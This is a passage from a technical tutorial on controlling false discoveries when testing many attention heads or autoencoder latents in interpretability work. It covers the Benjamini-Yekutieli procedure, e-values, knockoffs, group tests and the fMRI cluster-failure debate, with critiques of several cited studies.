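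however many tests there are. At q = 5%, this is about 20%. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, have since improved the procedure that Su derived from this result. The bound is much better than 54.9% for 32,768 latents, but 20% is still far above the target.

*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) gives a bound on the FDR under negative dependence without a factor like c(m). Its authors believe this is the first such bound and expect later work to tighten it. In simple cases, negative correlation raises the FDR very little. For one-sided tests on the two null heads with a correlation of −0.64, the FDR of BH at 5% exceeds 5% by at most 0.005 percentage points. It is also impossible for every pair in a large set of tests to have a strong negative correlation. If every pair among 144 heads has the same correlation, it can't be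 lower than −1/143.

A researcher who has the full table of effects can test BH on data like their own. They subtract each unit's average from its column, then flip the signs of whole rows at random, as in the maximum-statistic test. The resulting table has no real effects but keeps the original correlations. They add a plausible effect to some of the units, compute the p-values, run BH and record what share of the discoveries are false. The average share over a thousand repetitions estimates the FDR. This estimate depends on the effects they add, so it doesn't prove that BH controls the FDR, but it is better evidence than an untested assumption of PRDS.

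### The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (BY) controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests by running BH at q/c(m) instead of q. The threshold at rank i becomes i × q/(m × c(m)). Since c(144) is about 5.55 and c(32,768) is about 10.97, running BY at 5% is the same as running BH at 0.90% for the 144 heads and at 0.46% for the 32,768 latents.

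On the earlier list of ten small p-values from 144 heads, BH found eight heads, but BY finds only two. The third p-value, 0.0003, is above BY's third threshold of 3 × 0.05/(144 × 5.55) = 0.00019, and every later p-value is also above its own threshold. Bonferroni found three heads and Holm's procedure found four, although both control the FWER, which is a stronger guarantee than controlling the FDR.

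BY's threshold at rank i is i/c(m) times the Bonferroni threshold. With 144 tests, BY's threshold is lower than Bonferroni's for the first five ranks and higher from the sixth. So if BY selects five or fewer heads, Bonferroni selects them too. With 32,768 tests, the same holds for up to ten selections.

BY is a poor default for a search that will probably find only a handful of heads. Bonferroni and Holm are also valid under any dependence, and Holm or the maximum-statistic test would usually find more. BY becomes useful when the researcher expects dozens of discoveries. If 60 latents pass at an FDR of 10%, the BY threshold is about 5.5 times the Bonferroni threshold at the same level. The researcher has to choose one procedure in advance, because running two at 5% each and reporting the longer list can give an FDR of up to 10%.

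### What BY costs

In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) ran both BH and BY on recordings of 80 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They trained a denoising model, similar to those that generate images, on short windows of neural activity. They used it to estimate how strongly each neuron's activity influences every other neuron's a fraction of a second later. At each time lag, they ran two-sided tests on all 6,320 directed pairs.

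They chose BY at 10%. When they compared BH and BY at levels of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, BY was more conservative, as it must be. With 6,320 tests, c(m) is about 9.33, so BY at 10% gives the same connections as BH at about 1.07%. Switching from BH to BY at 10% therefore loses as many connections in their data as tightening BH from 10% to about 1%.

Kinger and colleagues preferred BY because all the tests share one model and use overlapping windows. The shared model is a good reason to expect unknown dependence between tests. The overlap also makes successive observations of the *same* pair dependent, which BY can't correct for. They handled this separately with standard errors that allow for correlation over time. Ignoring it would have overstated the significance by a factor of three.

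They justified the lenient 10% level partly by arguing that false connections would not match independent maps of the worm's nervous system. This is a weak safeguard because their scores distinguished anatomically connected pairs from unconnected ones only slightly better than chance (0.581 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study also observed the neurons without intervening on them.

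Goeman ran BH on several well-known data sets, and Xu and colleagues ran BY on the same ones, so we can combine their counts. All counts are for an FDR of 5%.

| Data set | Tests | BH discoveries | BY discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US school assessments | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| Example p-values from the fdrtool software | 4,289 | 767 | 129 |
| Gene activity in breast cancer | 4,919 | 1,340 | 614 |
| Gene activity in leukaemia | 7,128 | 1,249 | 617 |

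BY loses about half of BH's discoveries in three of the data sets and five-sixths in the fourth. The loss is largest when many p-values fall just below the BH threshold, which happens when most of the real effects are weak.

Interpretability researchers can often make up the lost power by using more prompts. If a one-sided search of 144 heads finds eight at an FDR of 5%, the weakest of them needs a z-score of at least 2.77 with BH and 3.29 with BY. BY therefore needs about 41% more prompts to detect the same effect. For 60 latents out of 32,768 at an FDR of 10%, it needs about 36% more. That is a small increase when prompts are easy to produce, but this approach doesn't help if the researcher has only ten templates.

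*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a modified version of BY as part of a method for inferring causal graphs from many tests on the same data.

### How far one study can be from the average

All these guarantees concern an average, and correlation can leave the average unchanged while making individual studies very different from one another.

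Suppose none of the 144 heads has an effect and the researcher runs a one-sided test on each at p < 0.05. The expected number of false positives is 7.2, however correlated the tests are. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation is 2.6, so most studies have between 5 and 10 false positives. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 14.4, and nearly 40% of studies have no false positives while about 5% have 36 or more.

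BH has the same problem. Suppose 20 of the 144 heads have overwhelming effects, the other 124 have none, and the researcher runs BH at 5% on one-sided tests. The FDR is 4.3% if the 124 null heads are independent, and no higher if each pair of them has a correlation of 0.5. The table gives approximate shares of studies.

| Result for one study | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No false discoveries | 40% | 79% |
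| At least a fifth of the discoveries are false | Under 1% | 6% |
| At least half of the discoveries are false | Almost never | 2% |

When tests are correlated, most studies have a lower share of false discoveries than 4.3%, and a few have a much higher share. A researcher can't tell from the list of discoveries alone which kind of study they have.

Efron showed in 2007 that correlation can make the histogram of null z-scores in a single study much wider or narrower than the standard bell curve. A researcher who assumes the standard curve will underestimate or overestimate the number of false discoveries in that study. This was one of Efron's reasons for using an empirical null.

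In 2011, Schwartzman and Lin found that correlation between tests can greatly increase both the bias and the variance of FDR estimates. In some cases, such as when all pairs of tests are equally correlated, the estimate doesn't converge as the number of tests grows, because adding tests doesn't average out a random influence common to all of them. In the example of the 144 heads, the share of null heads that pass p < 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when the correlation is 0.5. For 32,768 latents with the same correlation, it is still about 10 points, compared with 0.12 if they are independent.

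A researcher who has run BH at 5% can therefore claim only that the procedure meets its target on average, if its conditions hold. More than 5% of their particular list may be false. To make a stronger claim about that list, they need to limit the probability that the false discovery proportion exceeds some value. Xu and colleagues call this probability the *false discovery exceedance*.

Sign flips are a simple way to do this. The researcher fixes a threshold before seeing the results, flips the signs of whole rows several thousand times, and counts how many units pass the threshold each time, including the unflipped table as one of the flips. The 95th percentile of these counts is a 95% confidence upper limit on the number of false discoveries. In the earlier example, eight heads pass a threshold of p < 0.003. If the tests are one-sided and have a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile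 is two, so the researcher can be 95% confident that at least six of the eight have real effects.

### E-values

Another way to deal with dependence is to replace p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, so a single test at the 5% level can reject the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20.

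A researcher can compute an e-value from the same column of effects as the sign-flip test. If d₁, ..., dₙ are the effects of one unit on n independent prompts, then

e = exp(λ × Σdᵢ − λ² × Σdᵢ²/2)

is an e-value for any λ > 0 chosen without looking at those effects. Under the null hypothesis, an effect of size a is equally likely to be a or −a. The average of exp(λa) and exp(−λa) is never more than exp(λ²a²/2), and the second term in the formula divides by exactly that amount. Large positive effects give large e-values.

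For 100 prompts with an average effect of 0.15 logits and a standard deviation of 0.5, the effects add up to 15 and their squares to about 27. With λ = 0.5, the e-value is exp(7.5 − 3.375), or about 62. This is well above 20, but the same data gave a p-value of 0.003, which looks like stronger evidence. E-values are more flexible than p-values, but they usually make the evidence look weaker.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) introduced the *e-BH procedure*:

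1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank k for which the e-value is at least m/(kq).
3. Reject the null hypotheses for the k largest e-values.

e-BH is BH with 1/e in place of the p-value, but it controls the FDR at q under any dependence, without c(m). If e-BH makes R discoveries, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most qe/m. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, so the proportion is at most q/m times the sum of the null units' e-values. Each null e-value averages at most 1, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even if the terms are dependent. The FDR is therefore at most q × m₀/m.

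e-BH tends to make fewer discoveries than it could, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the method's actual FDR is often far below the target. For eight discoveries among 144 heads at 5%, each e-value has to be at least 360. With the formula above and the best possible λ, that requires a z-score of 3.43, compared with 3.29 for BY and 2.77 for BH. For 60 latents out of 32,768 at 10%, e-BH and BY both require a z-score of about 4.15. A badly chosen λ raises the z-score e-BH requires. The researcher can choose λ using separate prompts, or average the e-values for several values of λ, since an average of e-values is also an e-value.

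This e-value is useful for interpretability mainly because it is a product with one factor per prompt. The researcher can look at the results, run more prompts and multiply in the new factors. Unlike an ordinary p-value, the e-value stays valid whenever they decide to stop. If prompts share templates, each factor has to use the total effect for a template instead of the effect for a single prompt.

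### Closed procedures

Both e-BH and BY leave some room for improvement. Their bound is q × m₀/m, which is below q whenever some units have real effects. Xu and colleagues found a way to use that slack. For a proposed list of discoveries R, they consider every set S of units that could be the true nulls and require

average e-value in S ≥ (share of R that belongs to S) / q

One of these sets is the actual set of null units. The average e-value in that set has an expectation of at most 1, so the expected share of false discoveries in R is at most q. This is the *closed* version of e-BH, and it is also valid under any dependence.

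Suppose two heads have e-values of 32 and 12, and q is 5%. Ordinary e-BH needs one e-value of at least 40 or two of at least 20, so it reports neither head. The closed version can report both. If only one head is null, half the list is false, so that head's e-value must be at least 0.5/0.05 = 10, and both e-values meet that threshold. If both heads are null, the whole list is false, so the average e-value must be at least 1/0.05 = 20, and it is 22.

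Checking every set S separately would be impossible for 144 heads, which have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, but Xu and colleagues give much faster algorithms. Closed BY works similarly, but first converts p-values to e-values with a formula that depends on the size of S. It never makes fewer discoveries than BY. At an FDR of 5%, it increased the number of discoveries from 129 to 145 in the fdrtool data, from 614 to 677 in the breast cancer data and from 617 to 648 in the leukaemia data. These gains of 5% to 12% come with the same FDR guarantee as BY, but they close only a small part of the gap between BY and BH.

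Goeman has since done the same for BH. *Closed BH* is valid under PRDS, or a weaker condition, and never makes fewer discoveries than BH. On the same three data sets, it made 801 discoveries instead of 767, 1,412 instead of 1,340 and 1,275 instead of 1,249. The gain is largest when many units have real effects. Estimating m₀ from the data, as q-values do, uses the same slack, but Goeman notes that such methods can make fewer discoveries than BH and have not been proven valid under PRDS.

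Closed procedures also let researchers choose among several valid lists after seeing the results. In the example with two heads, they could report both heads or only the one with an e-value of 32. They couldn't report only the head with an e-value of 12, because a list containing that head alone requires an e-value of at least 20. Xu and colleagues point out that a procedure that allowed every selection from its list would have to control the FWER.

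## Using knockoffs to separate correlated units

The procedures so far test each unit separately and then allow for dependence between the tests. The knockoff method instead compares each unit with a *knockoff*, a synthetic copy of its activations. The copy has the same correlations with the other units but no information of its own about the outcome. A unit counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its knockoff does.

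*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced the method for linear models with at least as many observations as variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of variables and any relationship between the variables and the outcome. In this version, called *model-X knockoffs*, the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the variables but doesn't need to know anything about how the outcome depends on them. This partly suits neural networks, because researchers can record activations on as much unlabelled text as they like.

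The method uses recorded activations and involves no interventions, so its null hypothesis is different from those in earlier sections. If Xⱼ is the activation of unit j and Y is the outcome, unit j is null when

Y is independent of Xⱼ, given the activations of all the other units

Suppose latent A responds to praise in film reviews, and latent B is active on most of the same reviews. Both correlate with a positive verdict, so separate tests would probably flag both. If B's activation gives no further information about the verdict once A's is known, B is null and knockoffs should leave it out.

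A unit can also be non-null without being correlated with the outcome. Candès and colleagues give an example with two independent units, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither unit is correlated with the outcome, but together they determine it, so neither is null.

Knockoffs cannot detect a unit's effect when another unit duplicates it perfectly. In the earlier network where A and B both copy the input, each unit is null because the other already provides the same information. Ablating them one at a time also failed to detect their effect.

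### The swap condition

Knockoffs X̃₁, ..., X̃ₘ have to meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of units with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2m variables unchanged.
2. Given the real activations, the knockoffs are independent of the outcome.

The second condition holds automatically if the researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome. The first is much harder to meet. With three units, swapping the second and third means that

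(X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) and (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃)

must have the same distribution. Shuffling each unit's activations between prompts would not achieve this, because it removes the correlations between units. A null unit could then beat its shuffled copy just by being correlated with an informative unit.

If the activations are jointly normal, the researcher only has to match averages and covariances. The knockoffs have the same averages and covariances as the real units, and

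Cov(Xⱼ, X̃ₖ) = Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) for two different units
Cov(Xⱼ, X̃ⱼ) = Var(Xⱼ) − sⱼ

A larger sⱼ makes a unit easier to distinguish from its knockoff, which gives the test more power. Strong correlations between units limit how large sⱼ can be. The simplest construction uses the same s for every unit, at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If two units with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is at most 0.01, so s is at most 0.02. Every other unit with a variance of 1 then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own knockoff, even if it has no near-duplicate. Candès and colleagues also describe constructions that choose a separate sⱼ for each unit. In genetics, they grouped highly correlated variables and tested one representative from each group.

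### Coin flips and the threshold

The researcher next fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the units and all the knockoffs. A common choice is the *lasso*, a regression that shrinks many coefficients to zero. The statistic for unit j is

Wⱼ = |coefficient of the unit| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A large positive W is evidence that the unit has information of its own. Other measures of importance also work if swapping a unit with its knockoff reverses the sign of that unit's W and leaves every other W unchanged.

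For a null unit, the swap reverses the sign of W without changing the joint distribution of the activations, the knockoffs and the outcome, so positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the sizes of all the W values, the signs for the null units are independent coin flips. This holds however strongly the units are correlated, so the method needs neither PRDS nor the factor c(m).

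The coin flips give an estimate of the number of false discoveries. About as many null units should have W ≥ t as W ≤ −t, so the researcher can count the units with W ≤ −t. The *knockoff+* procedure selects every unit with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t among the observed sizes of W for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose twelve units have W values of 5.1, 4.0, 3.6, 3.1, 2.7, −2.2, 1.9, 1.6, 1.4, −1.1, 0.8 and −0.5, and q is 25%.

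| t | Units with W ≥ t | Units with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 1.4 | 8 | 1 | 25% |
| 1.1 | 8 | 2 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 44% |

The smallest t that meets the condition is 1.4, so the procedure selects eight units.

Without the extra 1 in the numerator, the ratio would be 0/1 whenever the W with the largest absolute value was positive. If every unit is null, this happens half the time, so at least half of such studies would report a false discovery. With the extra 1, the FDR is at most q for any sample size, as long as the knockoffs meet both conditions.

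But because of the extra 1, knockoff+ returns either no units or at least 1/q of them, which is ten at an FDR of 10% and twenty at 5%. At either level, it couldn't return the list of eight heads that BH found in the earlier example. If only eight heads had real effects, knockoff+ at 5% would usually return none.

For short lists of units, researchers can instead use the *conditional randomisation test*. They repeatedly draw new activations for one unit from their distribution given the other units, and recompute the unit's importance each time to get a p-value. SCEPTRE works similarly when it reassigns guide RNAs according to technical factors. The conditional randomisation test needs many model fits for every unit, whereas knockoffs need one fit in total.

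In genetics, one real effect can make a stretch of correlated variants look important. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to a British study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. The method also avoids regression p-values, which can be badly wrong when there are many variables. In their simulations with 200 variables and 500 observations, logistic regression gave a variable with no effect p < 0.05 about 17% of the time.

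### Looking for sentiment in Pythia-70M

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to the latents of a sparse autoencoder on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 samples from SST-2, a collection of film review text labelled positive or negative. The autoencoder has 32,768 latents, too many to estimate a covariance matrix reliably, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This selection did not use the labels, so it did not favour latents that predict sentiment by chance.

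Enkhbayar generated Gaussian knockoffs with the same s for every latent and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 variables. At q = 0.1, the knockoff+ threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553.

These numbers show how many latents had strongly negative values. If N latents had W at or below −0.158, then

(1 + N)/129 ≤ 0.1

so N is at most 11. It was probably exactly 11, because with only ten the threshold could have moved further down, past the next negative value. The method therefore estimates that about 11 or 12 of the 129 discoveries are false.

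There is good evidence that the 512 latents as a group contain information about sentiment. W was positive for 332 of them, whereas if all were null, about 256 would be positive, with a standard deviation of 11. The evidence is much weaker for Enkhbayar's conclusion that about a quarter of the latents are genuine and the rest are noise or spurious correlations, and for the guarantee that at most 10% of the discoveries are false.

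### Are the other latents noise?

The guarantee depends on the swap condition, which Gaussian knockoffs can't meet for sparse autoencoder latents because the real and knockoff activations are easy to tell apart. For example, latent 26371, one of those selected, is active on only 5.2% of the samples. Its real activation is zero on the rest and never negative, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative.

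This mismatch can create false discoveries. Suppose latent A is always 0, 1 or 2, latent B is 1 when A is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 whenever A is above 0. B is null because A determines it. But the outcome is exactly 0.5A + 0.5B, so a linear model gives B as much weight as A. B's Gaussian knockoff gets no weight because it reproduces only B's linear correlations. The method therefore selects B, and more data makes this mistake more certain. An exact knockoff would have to be identical to B, so B's W would be zero.

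It is hard to say how often this happens with real latents. Candès and colleagues found in early simulations that knockoffs tolerate some error in the assumed distribution, but they used other kinds of data. A researcher can check by inventing labels that depend non-linearly on a few chosen latents, running the whole procedure on them, and counting the false discoveries.

Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% would be an average, so this list could contain a higher share of false discoveries. The list also comes from one random set of knockoffs, and another set would give a somewhat different one. The null hypothesis covers only the 512 latents in the analysis, so a latent could be selected because it is correlated with an informative one among the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out.

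A simpler objection to the claim that the other 383 latents are noise is that a latent can fail to pass because its effect is weak, because its knockoff is too similar to it, or because another latent carries the same information. Of the 383, 203 had a positive W. If N is 11, at most 169 had a negative W between the two thresholds. The excess of at least 34 positive values is weak evidence that the procedure missed some informative latents, because a difference of 34 is only 1.8 standard deviations from an even split.

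Null latents should have negative values half the time, and the knockoff procedure relies on those values to estimate the number of false discoveries. A list with no negative values would therefore suggest a problem. Enkhbayar, however, treats the latents with the most negative values as actively misleading.

The paper supports the split between selected and rejected latents with two further figures, but neither adds much support. The first is a Cohen's d of 1.79, meaning that the groups' average W differs by 1.79 standard deviations. Some difference is inevitable because W defines the groups. If all 512 values came from a single bell curve, separating the top quarter from the rest would give a d of about 2.5.

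The second is the classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, measured on its own training data. A linear model with 1,024 variables can fit roughly 70% of 4,096 random labels correctly, so 77.4% is weak evidence if the classifier used all the latents and knockoffs, as the main text reports. A figure caption says the classifier reached the same accuracy using only the selected latents, which would be stronger evidence.

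Most importantly for a causal search, the outcome is the text's label, not the model's output. A latent could track sentiment perfectly without affecting the model's next word. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the associations need not be causal and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

### Using the model's own output

Enkhbayar describes the study as the first use of knockoffs in mechanistic interpretability, but *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) had already used them to select neurons in image classifiers. It recorded a layer's activations on images of one class and used the activation of that class's output neuron as the outcome. For studying the model, this is a better outcome than a human label because it measures what the network computed.

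Conditioning on the other neurons in a layer also brings the method closer to a causal test. In these networks, the activations in one layer completely determine the output. If the output still depends on a neuron once all the others in its layer are fixed, changing that neuron alone must be able to change the output. Every true discovery therefore has some influence on the output. But a neuron that influences the output is still null if the other neurons in its layer determine its activation.

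Knockoffs have the same drawback as a point null. In the last hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, so any neuron is non-null if it has a non-zero weight and some variation that the other neurons don't determine. Almost no discovery in that layer can be false, so the FDR guarantee is of very little help in identifying which neurons matter most.

Vu and colleagues chose target FDR levels between 2% and 10% for LeNet, a small network they trained on handwritten digits, and between 20% and 60% for VGG, a larger network. They repeated the procedure 50 times to get more stable results, but the FDR guarantee covers only a single run, so a list that combines several runs needs its own justification.

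Unlike Enkhbayar, they followed up with interventions. They added noise to a layer's activations while protecting the selected neurons, and accuracy usually stayed higher than when they protected neurons chosen by four standard attribution methods. This is evidence that the selected neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't test each one.

This reasoning about influence is harder to apply to a language model. Its output depends on activations at many token positions, and an autoencoder's latents reproduce those activations only approximately. So a latent can predict the output because both depend on something the researcher didn't record.

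### Informative heads that seem to do nothing

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared the information in attention heads with their causal effects in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of cells. For each gene whose activity researchers had reduced in an earlier CRISPR experiment, Kendiukhov used the attention between genes to predict which others would change.

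Attention alone scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Three simple measurements of each gene, such as how much its activity varies, together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed that by −0.0004. Attention is therefore informative on its own but adds nothing to the simpler measurements. Knockoffs are meant to distinguish variables like this from those that add information beyond the others.

Kendiukhov then ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships between genes, and removed the top heads. Removing the top five made no significant difference. The table compares larger groups of top-ranked heads with random groups.

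| Heads removed | Drop in score, top-ranked heads | p-value | Drop in score, random heads | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.60 | 0.0071 | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The results for 10 and 20 heads fit this, but removing 50 random heads did no significant damage, so the damage depends heavily on which random heads are removed.

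The outcome measure may explain much of the pattern. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score for attention in layer 13 alone. If the study measured all the ablations by that score, removing a head in a later layer couldn't change it. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 did leave the score exactly the same. Regulatory information is strongest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may be in layers too late to affect the measurement, while a random group includes more early heads.

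In another of Kendiukhov's checks, however, replacing the attention patterns of the top ten heads with uniform ones changed the model's final output 23 times as much as doing the same to ten random heads. The top heads therefore affect what the model computes, even though they hardly affect this score. The study is good evidence that a head with information about a subject doesn't necessarily influence a particular outcome.

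### When to use knockoffs as a filter

Knockoffs can reduce the number of interventions a researcher has to run, but they can't replace them entirely. Ablating each of 32,768 latents on 500 prompts takes about 16 million runs of the model. Recording activations for a knockoff analysis takes one run per prompt, and ablating each of 129 selected latents on 500 prompts takes another 64,500.

Filtering with knockoffs before intervening is worthwhile when there are thousands of correlated units and the researcher expects dozens of discoveries. Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes so little compute that a filter only adds a chance of losing important ones. The filter's outcome variable should be the measure that the interventions will later use, such as the logit difference, because a filter based on labels could discard latents that drive the output but carry little information about the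 label.

The researcher should group near-duplicate latents before applying the knockoff filter, then keep the whole group if its representative passes. Otherwise, the filter may keep one latent and discard its near-duplicate, even if the model relies on the discarded one. The researcher can then use simulated outcomes to estimate how many influential latents the filter is likely to miss.

The 10% FDR limits the average share of selected latents that have no information of their own. It doesn't limit the share that have no causal effect, because any number of the informative latents could have none. The interventions therefore need their own p-values and correction, computed on prompts that the filter didn't use.

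## Testing layers, groups and single units together

A researcher can also intervene on several units at once and test them as a group. Ablating all 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small together takes 12 tests instead of 144, so the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.00035 to 0.0042. A group test can also detect effects that are spread across heads and too small to detect in any single one, and effects that single-unit tests miss because the units are redundant.

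Suppose each of the 12 heads in a layer has a true average effect of 1.5 standard errors, and the effects add up when the researcher ablates the whole layer. In one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, each head has a 3% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. In units of one head's standard error, the layer's total effect is 12 × 1.5 = 18 and its standard error is √12 ≈ 3.5. The layer's effect is therefore 5.2 of its own standard errors from zero, and it passes a test corrected for 12 layers more than 99% of the time.

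This gain shrinks quickly when the heads' effects are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the standard error of the total is 8.8 instead of 3.5, and the layer passes only 27% of the time. A group can also seem to have no effect because its members' effects oppose each other, as with Wang's writers and cancellers, so group tests complement tests on single units but don't replace them.

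### The cost of testing pairs

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Ablating every pair on 500 prompts takes about 5.1 million runs of the model, compared with 72,000 for single heads. The stricter Bonferroni threshold also raises the required z-score from 3.58 to 4.57, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about 63% more prompts. Most of the extra computation therefore comes from the number of pairs. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs of latents, so a researcher would have to test a small selection of them.

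If 20 of the 144 heads matter, 2,670 pairs contain at least one of them, and most of those pairs will have a joint effect. To find redundant heads, the researcher should therefore test the null hypothesis that the pair has no interaction, rather than that it has no joint effect.

*Hypergraph Variable Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Organ, Kenney and Gu, 2026) proposes a way to count discoveries when the tested sets overlap. The paper is about variables that predict an outcome, but the same count works for heads. Each of 144 heads either matters or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ possibilities before any test. Discovering that a particular head matters halves that number and counts as one discovery. Discovering that at least one of two heads matters rules out only a quarter of the possibilities, so it counts as log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 of a discovery. If all 143 pairs containing one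 particular head are significant, the total is just under one discovery, because that head alone could explain them all.

### Clusters in brain images

Brain imaging researchers have long tested groups of voxels. In *cluster-extent inference*, they choose a threshold for single voxels, such as p < 0.001, and find the connected clusters of voxels that pass it. They then report the clusters that are larger than chance would produce. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* gives the rationale that two neighbouring voxels are less likely to both pass the threshold by chance than a single voxel is.

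The size of the clusters that chance would produce depends on how smooth the noise is. The standard software packages calculated this size using *random field theory*, which treats the image as a smooth random surface. For clusters, the theory assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain.

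Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the software on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They made up the timing of a task that nobody had performed, then analysed the scans as if the task had been real. They ran about three million analyses, in which they either looked for activity in one group or compared two groups drawn at random. Any significant result was a false positive, and 5% of the analyses should have contained one.

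An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), gives results for 396 of these scans. With a voxel threshold of p < 0.01, up to 60% of analyses found a false cluster. A threshold of p < 0.001 worked much better. Tests on single voxels were valid but often too strict. The study also tested an informal rule that accepted any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at p < 0.001. With all but one of the software tools, this rule gave false positives in 50% to 90% of analyses. A similar rule led to the apparent activity in the dead salmon.

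The main reason was that distant voxels were more strongly correlated than the bell-shaped curve allows, so large clusters occurred by chance more often than the theory predicted. Permutation tests, which make no assumption about smoothness, were accurate for comparisons between two groups.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that random field theory is an approximation that holds only at high thresholds, and that p < 0.001 is usually high enough. They also objected that the made-up task had the same timing for everyone, so the analyses of one group could have picked up real fluctuations that people shared. In a commentary on the study, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results depend heavily on the voxel size researchers choose when resampling the images.

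Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, gave each person a different random timing, and the error rates were no lower. This answers the objection about timing. The two sides largely agree that p < 0.01 is too lenient a threshold for clusters. Eklund and colleagues also investigated why sign-flip tests had sometimes failed for single groups. In one data set, the cause was an artefact near large veins that appeared in the same place in many people. Flipping signs can't remove such an artefact, because it makes the group's average effect nonzero. Removing the artefacts and using two-sided tests brought the error rate down to 5%.

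The 2016 paper originally implied that the problem affected 40,000 publications, but its authors corrected this. Nichols estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, that about 3,500 papers had used the most problematic threshold and 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. The 2018 study estimated that about 2,500 papers had used that threshold. Many of the papers' conclusions may still be right, because a strong effect would survive a better test.

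### Groups for units that have no neighbours

Unlike voxels, the heads in a layer have no neighbours. If a researcher swaps two heads along with all their weights, the network computes the same function, so head 3 is no closer to head 4 than to head 11. The same is true of neurons and autoencoder latents. Researchers have to group these units by something other than position, such as their layer, which units are active together, or the strength of the connections between them.

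A researcher who has a graph of connections can still run a version of cluster-extent inference. They keep the units that pass a threshold, find the largest connected group, and compare its size with that of the largest group after each of several thousand sign flips. As in the maximum-statistic test, they flip whole rows, so the test doesn't assume smoothness. The researcher must build the graph without using the effects under test.

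Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested groups of neurons in image classifiers. They connected neurons by the size of their weights or by the correlation of their activations, divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, and split the clusters by layer to form the groups. To measure a group's importance, they removed its neurons and recorded the drop in accuracy. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

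With only 19 random groups, the smallest possible p-value for one group is 1/20, so no single group could have passed a correction. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the groups in each network with *Fisher's method*, which averages −ln(p) over the groups. They applied BH at 5% across the networks, clustering methods and four outcome measures. By their published p-values, 40 of the 80 tests were significant, which matches their reported cutoff of 40 × 0.05/80 = 0.025.

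Nineteen of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method were significant for the drop in accuracy. But the groups were clearly more important on average than random groups in only five combinations. Hod and colleagues conclude that clustering finds some unusually important groups, but that the typical group is not unusually important.

That conclusion is plausible, but greater variation between groups could produce the same pattern. A cluster of similar neurons may be much more or much less important than a random mixture. Suppose half the groups did more damage than all 19 of their random counterparts and the other half did less damage than all 19. Fisher's average would be about 1.9, compared with the 0.98 expected by chance, because very small p-values raise the average far more than very large ones lower it.

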